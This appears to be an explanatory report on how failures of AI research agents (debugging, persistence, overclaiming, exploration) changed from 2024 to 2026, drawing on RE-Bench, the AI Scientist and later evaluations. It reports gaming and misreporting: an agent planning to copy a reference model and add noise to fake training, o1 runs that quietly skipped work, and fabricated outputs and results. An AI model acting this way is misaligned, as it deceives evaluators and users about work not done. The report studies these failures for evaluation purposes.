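# Which failures of AI research agents faded between 2024 and 2026, and which did not

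## What are AI research agents, and what went wrong with them in 2024?

An AI research agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that plans, writes and runs code on a research task and then reports what it found, over many steps and with little or no human help. Nearly all of this research is in machine learning, such as making a training program faster, lowering a model's error, or testing whether a new method beats an old one. Interest in these agents comes partly from the hope that they could make science cheap, and partly from the worry that agents able to do AI research would speed up the development of more capable AI, including their own successors. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began to focus on this worry during 2024, and much of the evidence from that year comes from its tests.

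A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In a typical run, the model reads the task, drafts a plan, and writes some code or a command. The scaffold runs this on a real computer and returns the output, often an error message, which the model reads before revising. The cycle can repeat a hundred times or more, until the model submits an answer or its budget of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) runs out. If the task calls for a report, the model writes that too.

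Scaffolds range from simple to elaborate. METR's basic scaffold, Modular, gives the model Python and a command line, and does some simple trimming of old messages (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Triframe, another scaffold that METR used, is more elaborate. The model writes a plan and then proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it for variety. The model scores each command twice from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average (METR, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025). AIDE, an open-source scaffold, searches through a tree of versions of a single Python file.

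The choice of scaffold matters a good deal. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Neev Parikh of METR said that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on research tasks with AIDE than with Modular, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better with Modular. When METR first evaluated o1-preview, it found no capabilities beyond those of the best public model it had already tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. A score from 2024 therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and some apparent weaknesses of the model may have come from a bad pairing.

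### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A checkable task is one whose success a program can score, such as getting the loss (a model's measured error) below a given number, passing a set of tests, or making a script run in half the time. Often the agent can run the scoring program itself, so it always has a score to improve. An open-ended task has no automatic score. If someone asks an agent to find out why a training method works, the agent must decide what would count as an answer, and someone has to read the work to tell whether it has found one. Most measurements of agents in 2024 used checkable tasks, because a program can mark thousands of runs and a person cannot.

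Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far such tasks are from ordinary work by scoring METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including novelty, scarce resources and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. In their main set of software tasks, each additional kind of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. The relationship was loose but in the expected direction, and it means that good results on checkable tasks overstate what an agent can do with a real research question.

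### The time horizon

The same paper introduced the most widely used measure of progress in agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR paid professionals to do a large set of tasks and timed them, taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Agents then attempted every task about eight times. The last step fits a curve for each model:

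p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting the curve gives the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

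Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. The curve of success rate against task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should complete a four-hour task only about one time in five. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months across models from 2019 to early 2025.

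The hours in a model's horizon describe how hard the tasks are for a person, but people often misread them as the time the machine spends working. Anthropic warned against this in a passage that the personal site Ftrain quotes. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile of its uninterrupted turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was only about 42 minutes.

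### The model generations

Developers released frontier models in waves between 2024 and 2026, a few months apart. These are the names that matter most for research agents:

- **Mid-2024, the usual points of comparison:** OpenAI's GPT-4o (May) and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June).
- **Late 2024:** o1-preview (September), the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 22), o1 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 (both December).
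- **Early 2025:** Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) and OpenAI's o3 (April).
- **Mid-2025:** Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5, the generation that METR (2025) covered in its progress report for that summer.
- **Late 2025:** Claude Opus 4.5 (November).
- **Summer and autumn 2026:** Claude Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.
- **November 2026:** Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

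The agents that set the 2024 baseline ran mostly on o1-preview and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same name, so evaluators called them "old" and "new".

### RE-Bench

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a set of seven self-contained machine learning problems that can each occupy a specialist for about eight hours. In two of them, the agent has to make code run faster, either by rewriting a low-level function for a graphics processor (GPU) or by speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what the script does. In three more, the goal is a lower loss. One of these starts with a language model about the size of GPT-2 whose embedding layer, the table that turns words into numbers, has been scrambled. In another, the agent can do only small training runs and must find the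 best settings for a model that would need five times as much computation as the largest of them. In the third, it must build a language model without using division or exponentiation. In the last two problems, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2 to answer questions, and writes prompts and scaffolding that get GPT-3.5 to solve competition programming problems in Rust.

The ban on division is arbitrary. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* that such a twist keeps agents from reciting a memorized solution. The internet has many tutorials on building a language model, but none of them covers doing it without division.

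The code that comes with the task scores 0, and a reference solution, on which the task's author typically spent several days, scores 1. The scale between them is linear, but early gains are much easier than late ones, so moving from 0 to 0.2 means less than moving from 0.6 to 0.8. People and agents can both check their score at any point.

For comparison, METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR found them through staff members' professional networks, its own job applicants and graduate programs, and matched them to tasks in their specialty. They could use the internet and language models, and they averaged 0.64 after eight hours. METR simulated budgets of 16 and 32 hours by drawing two or four experts' runs on the same task and keeping the best. For agents, it split each time budget into separate runs, 30 minutes long for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two hours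 long for o1-preview, started each run from scratch and kept the best result.

The best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. At eight hours, the agents fell between the 10th and 40th percentile of the human attempts. An eight-hour agent run used about $123 worth of tokens, roughly a fifteenth of what METR paid a person.

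The agents' fourfold lead at two hours was less impressive than it sounds. Experts spent most of that time reading and getting oriented, so their scores were still close to zero. An agent, as Parikh put it, would readily write out a solution in three minutes and see what happened. METR also asked its experts to do well at two hours and as well as possible at eight, and it later acknowledged in the DeepSeek report that this instruction may have lowered their scores at both points. The lead was real, but it came mostly from how quickly agents wrote solutions. The one clear exception was the GPU function, where o1-preview produced the best solution of any participant, human or AI.

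The agents of 2024 rarely improved on their early work during a long run. Sixteen independent half-hour runs beat a single eight-hour run, and Parikh said that this held for all the models. The best strategy available was therefore to discard an agent's notes and start over every thirty minutes, which would be absurd for a human researcher.

The transcripts show why. Agents wrote something plausible, gained a little and then kept trying versions of the same approach. Some repeatedly ran out of GPU memory in the same way. Others built on an unfounded assumption and never revisited it, so their results got steadily worse. Agents often left GPUs idle. Parikh put the problem down to short-sightedness, a difficulty in planning far ahead and carrying out the plan. Length of memory does not seem to have been the main cause. The scaffold saved long outputs to files for the model to look up later,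 but he could not recall a model ever doing so.

In one run, the agent had to make the fine-tuning script finish sooner without changing its behavior. To check this, METR's scoring compared the weights of the resulting model (the numbers inside it) with those of a reference model, and the total difference had to stay below 4.3. The agent reasoned that a copy of the reference model would differ from it by zero, so it planned to copy that model into the output folder and skip the data preparation, the training and the file format conversion. It then planned to add small random values to some of the weights to simulate training. Nobody had prompted the agent to cheat, and METR was not looking for deception. Parikh still called it cheating, though he thought that misunderstanding the task could explain part of it. The random values are harder to explain that way, since they serve no purpose except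 to make the output look like the product of work that had not taken place.

### The AI Scientist

RE-Bench gave its agents a problem and a score, but Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, advertised its AI Scientist as able to automate the entire research lifecycle for around $15 a paper. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes the system, released in the second half of 2024, as a linear pipeline with four stages. A language model generates research ideas from a problem description and some starting code, writes and runs the experiments, analyzes the results and draws the figures, and finally writes a complete paper.

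Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported the first thorough outside test in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the system on GPT-4o and had it research ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It needed more help than the advertising implied. The user has to supply a working experiment in a particular format, a paper template and a few seed ideas, and just building the experiment took 15 hours. The system added ten ideas of its own to the two they gave it.

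Experiments for five of the twelve ideas never ran. The AI Scientist uses Aider, a separate coding assistant, to write the code. Aider gets up to five rounds to revise the experiment file, and in the failed cases it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. It made few revisions in the seven cases that did run, adding an average of 529 characters in the first round, about 8% of the file, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. In four of the seven, the length of the file hardly changed after the first round.

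One of the seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform by training it several times, each time holding back a different slice of the data. The standard version uses a fixed number of slices, k, while the e-fold version aims to save energy by using fewer. The system was supposed to compare settings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code used 2 throughout, and it never re-ran the standard version for comparison. It reported that the e-fold method was superior, although the method is designed only to save energy and can at best match the standard result.

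Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use rose and the paper did not test whether the one-second difference was meaningful. Some manuscripts still had placeholder text where the conclusions should have been. The system judged the novelty of its ideas by keyword searches on Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and labeled all twelve as new. They included micro-batching, a well-known technique, and e-fold cross-validation, although the index held papers using exactly that name. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, in part because they relied on one small dataset, but it missed the serious errors.

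This was a small test, which a third-year undergraduate ran with twelve ideas, one dataset and one template. GPT-4o was also weaker than the models METR used. But these limits don't cast doubt on the invented numbers or the impossible comparison, which anyone can see by checking the paper against the code. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They also found it remarkable that a machine could produce it for about $6, which was a fair reaction in early 2025.

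### Four kinds of failure

Four failure modes, that is, recurring ways for a run to go wrong, account for most of what evaluators saw in 2024.

A **debugging** failure occurs when the agent cannot find and fix a fault that stops the work, whether in its own code or in code it received. The AI Scientist's five failed experiments are an example. Another comes from the joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, which NIST (2024), the US standards agency, published. The British institute gave agents a training run with a much worse loss than it should have had and asked them to fix the bugs, which would take an expert one to two hours. The new Sonnet succeeded in 10% of its attempts, while GPT-4o and the older Sonnet never did. There were very few attempts, so the gap between 10% and zero means little, but it is clear enough that all three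 models had low success rates.

**Persistence** means continuing productive work while time, budget and room for improvement remain. An agent without it stops early or uses up its budget without making progress. The American institute had apparently seen agents stop early, or expected them to, because on its own set of machine learning tasks the tool for submitting an answer returned an error until the agent had used a third of its allotted messages. Kwa and colleagues sorted 32 failed runs by o1 according to their main cause, and in 16 of them the agent had given up partway or submitted an answer without checking it. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, an earlier model, had done this in 8 of 31 failed runs. Its most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 runs, against 2 for o1. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, since o1 solved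 more tasks and its failures came on harder ones.

**Overclaiming** is reporting more than the agent's own code, logs or data support. The AI Scientist's invented results are the plainest case. The system card for o1, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes another. The o1 models sometimes passed the automatic grader on tasks such as setting up a server to run the language model Mistral 7B. When staff read the successful runs, they found that the agents had left out major parts of the work without saying so, for instance by using an easier model than the one the task named. METR noticed a cruder form in DeepSeek-V3, which occasionally made up the output of functions that had produced none, or concluded that it had the solution when it did not. Overclaiming differs from the other failures in that it can hide them, because a run that ends in a false report of success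 may count as a success until someone reads the logs.

**Exploration** means choosing which ideas and experiments to try, and being willing to drop those that do not work. It includes backtracking, which means returning to an earlier decision and taking a different approach. The British institute watched the new Sonnet work on a program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. It improved on the other models by trying more distinct solutions. But it never tested a program on a small sample of the data or measured which part was slow, and it often went straight for a reasonable-looking solution instead of running experiments to learn about the problem. METR saw a related weakness in agents on its own benchmark, RE-Bench. When it tested DeepSeek-V3, it left out the task on predicting the best settings for a larger model, because agents tended to do well there by picking lucky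 numbers and would not try others. Taking the best of many runs rewarded that luck.

These categories overlap. The e-fold experiment fits all four because a coding error went unnoticed, the file barely changed after the first round, nobody re-ran the baseline, and the results favored a method that could not have won.

All four failures may come from one missing general ability, something like noticing that a line of work is going badly and changing course. If so, we would expect them to fade or last together. They may instead be separate gaps that training and better tools can close one at a time, which is roughly what Beel and colleagues assumed when they called the AI Scientist's faults technical hurdles rather than fundamental barriers.

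## How can a failure that has faded be told from one that has moved to harder tasks?

We can say that a failure has faded only if someone has counted it the same way for old and new models, and most published counts do not allow that. Among the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues sorted, giving up or submitting unchecked work made up about twice as large a share for o1 as for the older GPT-4. This does not mean that o1 did so twice as often, because o1 failed fewer runs. Suppose an older model fails 80 runs in 100 and gives up in a quarter of those, while a newer one fails 30 and gives up in half. The share of failures that involve giving up doubles, but their number falls from 20 to 15.

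### An illustrative example

Longer tasks can hide progress in a similar way. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent has the same small chance, p, of making an error that ruins the run at every step. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Agent | Chance of an unrecovered error per step | Steps in the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 50 | 36% |
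| Newer | 0.5% | 50 | 78% |
| Older | 2% | 400 | 0.03% |
| Newer | 0.5% | 400 | 13% |

An evaluator who gave the older agent 50-step tasks and the newer agent 400-step tasks would see success fall from 36% to 13%. The newer agent makes errors a quarter as often per step, but its tasks are eight times as long, so the improvement doesn't show in the success rate. It does show in the number of errors per step taken. If each run stops at its first unrecovered error, 100 runs by the older agent contain about 64 errors in 3,200 steps, or 2% per step, and 100 runs by the newer one contain about 87 errors in 17,300 steps, or 0.5% per step.

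In this example, the failure has faded on 50-step tasks but is still the usual outcome on 400-step tasks. A claim that agents have overcome a failure therefore means little without the length and kind of task. The example is simplified, because in real runs some steps are much riskier than others and agents recover from many of their errors.

### What a fair comparison needs

Old and new models should attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold, so that a difference in either cannot explain a change in the results. In 2024 the choice of scaffold could change which model looked better, though it may matter less now. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 critique, said METR did not test models in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The complaint was withdrawn when a reader pointed out that METR had tested both and found no significant difference from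 its own scaffold. Other readers were surprised, because scaffolds make a large difference on some other benchmarks.

The token budget should also be the same, and it has to be large enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its earlier name, ran frontier models at a wide range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and readers could easily mistake an agent that ran out of tokens for one that lacked persistence.

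A small token budget also hides differences between generations, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, one recent model could complete tasks of about 40 minutes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours at the same rate with 50 million. The trend across the previous year's frontier models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. More tokens did not help on a benchmark of health questions, where every model leveled off within its usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may only reflect a limit on turns or time.

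Failures should be counted as a share of the runs in which the agent had a chance to commit them. The AI Scientist started with twelve ideas and finished seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The other five experiments never ran, so it had no results from them to misreport. A newer system that was better at debugging might finish all twelve papers, which would give it more chances to overclaim. If it invented numbers in five of them, it would produce more false papers than The AI Scientist but overclaim at a lower rate, 42% instead of 57%.

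*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in an experiment. It defines "exposure" as the point in a run where the agent can first use the ability being tested. In the main task, which is about computer security, an agent has to find a piece of information, work through intermediate steps and then use what it found. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, often failed. Checkpoints during the runs showed that in many of the failed ones it had never found the information, although it appeared to have forgotten it.

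To test this explanation, the researchers gave the agent a hint that helped only with the search, and compared it with a useless message of the same length. Across 92 versions of the task, the agent found the information in 65.5% of runs with the useless message and 95.4% with the hint. They then repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash, changing only the model. The hint made things worse, and much of the failure came after the agent had found the information. The overall success rate would not have revealed this shift, and a fix for the old model's weakness would not have helped the new one.

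Finally, a comparison should use typical runs. METR's best-of-many scores on RE-Bench were a sensible measure of what the models could achieve, but a poor measure of how often they went wrong. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in sixteen runs, and its fifteen or so failed runs don't affect the score. If a newer agent succeeded nine times out of ten, best-of-sixteen scoring would show only a modest gain, even though the typical run had gone from failure to success.

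Few published studies meet all of these conditions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close in its design, although it is a pilot and tests people working with a model instead of the model alone. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Random assignment matters because more skilled researchers might otherwise have chosen the newer model.

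Rerunning the same tasks also shows regressions that averages hide. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Benchmarks that fill up, grow or leak

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. By early 2026 this was happening to METR's time horizon tasks. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the suite's 228 tasks were too short to narrow that range. For example, Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, but those tasks reveal almost nothing about where it starts to fail. A METR employee who replied to the April critique agreed that the model's real horizon was beyond what the suite could accurately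 measure. A failure that occurs mainly in runs of several days would hardly show up on such a benchmark, and could easily be mistaken for one that had faded.

The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, which creates the opposite problem. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one or two years. Most benchmark developers do the same. Each year's new benchmarks will therefore tend to show the current models failing, and a reader who compares each generation's score on the latest benchmark will see little progress. When METR enlarged its suite that month, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, it also re-estimated 14 models on the new version (METR, 2026). This keeps the old and new models comparable but changes the older models' published figures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty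 and colleagues at METR (2026) still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Training can also make a failure seem to fade. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that pass a check, and METR noted that they can turn any automatically scored task into a training exercise. Even if a developer never trains on the benchmark, its models may get far more practice on similar tasks than on ordinary research.

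The RE-Bench problems are the most relevant case for research agents, because METR includes five of them in its time horizon suite and all five are public. In a March analysis, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, on the problems that the older model did not always solve:

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions | 0% | 100% |
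| Get GPT-3.5 to solve Rust problems | 25% | 100% |
| Find the best settings for a larger model | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a scrambled embedding layer | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores looked legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimization problems, and suspected that the fall mostly reflected how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Either way, the table is good evidence that agents had become much better at these problems by early 2026, but weaker evidence about research that does not consist of improving a score.

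An agent that games the scoring can also appear to have improved, and a more capable agent might cheat more convincingly than the one that planned to copy the reference model in 2024. METR changed or removed some tasks for its January suite because they were easy to game. This helps, but only against tricks that someone has noticed.

### Failure lists and model judges

Researchers who diagnose runs tend to write their own lists of failures. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) identifies four types of failure in 900 runs: acting before checking the facts, replacing something missing with a plausible alternative, letting irrelevant data affect the reasoning, and fragile execution. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) groups the findings of 27 papers into six clusters. Neither list is organized around persistence or exploration, so an agent's decision to stop early has to be put in some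 other category or left out.

Even when two studies use the same word, they may mean different things. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), "planning error" accounts for 94.9% of the failures on embodied tasks, where an agent must carry out actions in a precise order. When Parikh blamed RE-Bench agents' short-sightedness on poor planning, he meant that they struggled to think hours ahead about a research problem. If one study found many planning errors in 2024 and the other found few in 2026, we could conclude very little from the difference.

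*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* used a model judge to label 3,132 runs. Model judges make it possible to read that many runs, but their mistakes matter more as a failure becomes rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of clean runs. If the true rate falls from 40% to 4%, the measured rate falls only from 42% to about 13%, because most of the runs flagged at the lower rate are false alarms. A judge can also overstate improvement if newer agents write more persuasive reports and it misses more of their failures. Judges therefore need testing against human readers on each generation of agents they label. AISI published a statistical framework for testing judges in July 2025.

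### Test scores and human review

A small study that METR published in August 2025 is the most direct demonstration that automated scoring can miss a failure. It used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each one in a basic scaffold, starting from the code as it was before the human fix. METR then ran the human developer's tests, which the agent had not seen.

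The agent's work passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Its time horizon was about an hour, so this is close to what METR's other tasks would predict. METR's researchers then picked one run at random for each of 15 issues and read the code to judge whether a maintainer could accept it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was acceptable as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

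| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the whole job had taken a maintainer. Apart from problems with core function, the problems were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed, so METR could infer little about the rest of the work from a passing result. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. Some of those runs could otherwise have counted as successes.

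Fifteen runs is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. Both projects have stricter standards than most code has to meet, and METR had spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. The study covered one model, so it does not show whether the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments was closing.

A larger follow-up from March 2026 addressed most of this. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. All the models had used the same scaffold, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To account for inconsistency among reviewers, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these,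 and METR scored the models relative to that figure. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the models' patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more. Many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker. Opus 4's failures had become less serious, though it would look like a clear advance on test scores alone and like no advance on acceptances alone.

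METR also found that the gap between tests and review widened by about 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak because the effect is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thought better instructions might fix many of the remaining problems.

### Horizons and units

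The time horizon seems to avoid some of these problems because it places every model on one scale, in hours of human work. How far to trust it depends on whether the question is about the trend or about one model. In November, the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data. METR treats the time a task takes people as a known number, although it often comes from a handful of successful attempts, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results.

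The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error that stretches every task by the same factor shifts all the models' horizons together, so it does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they really are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

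Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon need not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model changes with the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person about two minutes and those that take 30. So going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

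Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the more basic problem is that capability has no natural unit. A test score measures something like the ability to answer the test's questions, which is only loosely related to what people care about. That is enough to rank models, so one that scores higher is probably better, but it is not enough to tell how much better. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a math test isn't necessarily 50% better at math than someone who scores 4. Time horizons do have a unit, but it is a unit of human time. If capability were proportional to those hours, the move from Opus 4.5 (nearly five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling.

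METR's January note defends the slope of the trend but does not claim precision about any single model. This answers the statistical worry but not Lewis's, because even a very well-measured slope would still describe growth in hours.

It is easier to tell whether a failure has faded than how much more capable agents have become. Errors on a fixed set of tasks can be counted, and the count has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that agents make an error a quarter as often as before, though this does not mean they are four times as good at research.

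### Ranking the evidence

These considerations put the available evidence in a rough order, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Same-task reruns with a reading of the runs.** Old and new models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold and an adequate budget, and people or well-tested judges count each failure per opportunity. The experiment by Shao and colleagues and METR's maintainer reviews come nearest to this, although neither used research tasks.
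2. **Same-task reruns that only a program scores.** The RE-Bench comparison of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 belongs here. Such reruns can establish that agents now succeed where they used to fail, but not which failure went away, and both training and gaming can inflate the gain.
3. **Trends on a changing set of tasks,** such as time horizons, provided that someone re-estimates the older models. They are good for the direction and rough speed of progress, and say little about any particular failure.
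4. **Diagnoses of a single generation.** These can show in detail how current agents go wrong, but without an earlier count made with the same list they cannot show a change.
5. **Separate case studies,** such as a 2024 report on one system set beside a 2026 report on another. The tasks, scaffold, budget and standards may all differ, so a contrast between them is weak evidence that a failure has faded. A single well-documented case is still enough to prove that a failure occurs.

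## Can newer agents debug their way through the engineering?

A bug that crashes the program is easier for an agent to fix, because the crash produces an error message that usually includes the line where the program stopped. If the program runs to the end but does the wrong thing, the agent has to notice the problem before it can fix it. Agents failed in both ways in 2024. Five of The AI Scientist's experiments never ran, and its e-fold experiment ran but tested one setting instead of four.

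The British institute's debugging test from that year fell in between. The training code ran, but the agents knew from the start that its loss was much too high, so they only had to find out why. In most of the later evidence, too, the agent learns that its work is faulty from an error message, a score or a person, and newer agents have become much better at dealing with faults of that kind. There is less evidence about faults that the agent gets no sign of, and it is less encouraging.

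### RE-Bench after 2024

METR publishes logs of the runs behind its time horizon estimates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset built from these logs, gives success rates for 37 models on the seven RE-Bench problems. These are twelve of them:

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3% |
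| o3 | April 2025 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% |

RE-Bench's usual score is continuous, but the logs record each run only as a success or a failure, depending on whether its score reached a cut-off. This can exaggerate progress, because the success rate will jump from almost 0% to almost 100% if typical runs improve from slightly below the cut-off to slightly above it. The 97% is also not comparable with the human experts' average of 0.64 after eight hours, which is on the continuous scale.

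One advantage of the binary score over METR's original method is that it counts every run. Best-of-many scoring had put o1-preview ahead of the human experts at two hours, but only about 1% of the model's runs reached the cut-off.

The numbers are rough. The rate for Opus 4.6 matches 38 successes in 39 runs, and a few combinations of model and problem are missing from the data, so the models did not all face exactly the same set. Progress was also uneven, as the three OpenAI models in the dataset released after GPT-5 all scored below it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below the model it replaced. But these irregularities are small compared with the overall rise, from under 10% for every 2024 model to 97% for the best model of early 2026.

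Each problem requires the agent to write, run and repair training code many times, so an agent that kept getting stuck on crashes could not reach a 97% success rate. RE-Bench is less informative about hidden faults, because if the agent makes a change that quietly damages the model it is training, it can see the loss go up whenever it checks its score.

Opus 4.6 left almost no room for improvement on RE-Bench, so later comparisons need harder tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. This judgment rested mainly on the model's performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model quickly. It also drew on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit METR's summary. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development,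 but was not certain.

OpenAI uses a similar task. An agent gets one GPU and a baseline training script, and its score is the fraction by which it cuts the time needed to reach a target. The best human solution scores 72%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but notes that tuning a small training run does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a very large one.

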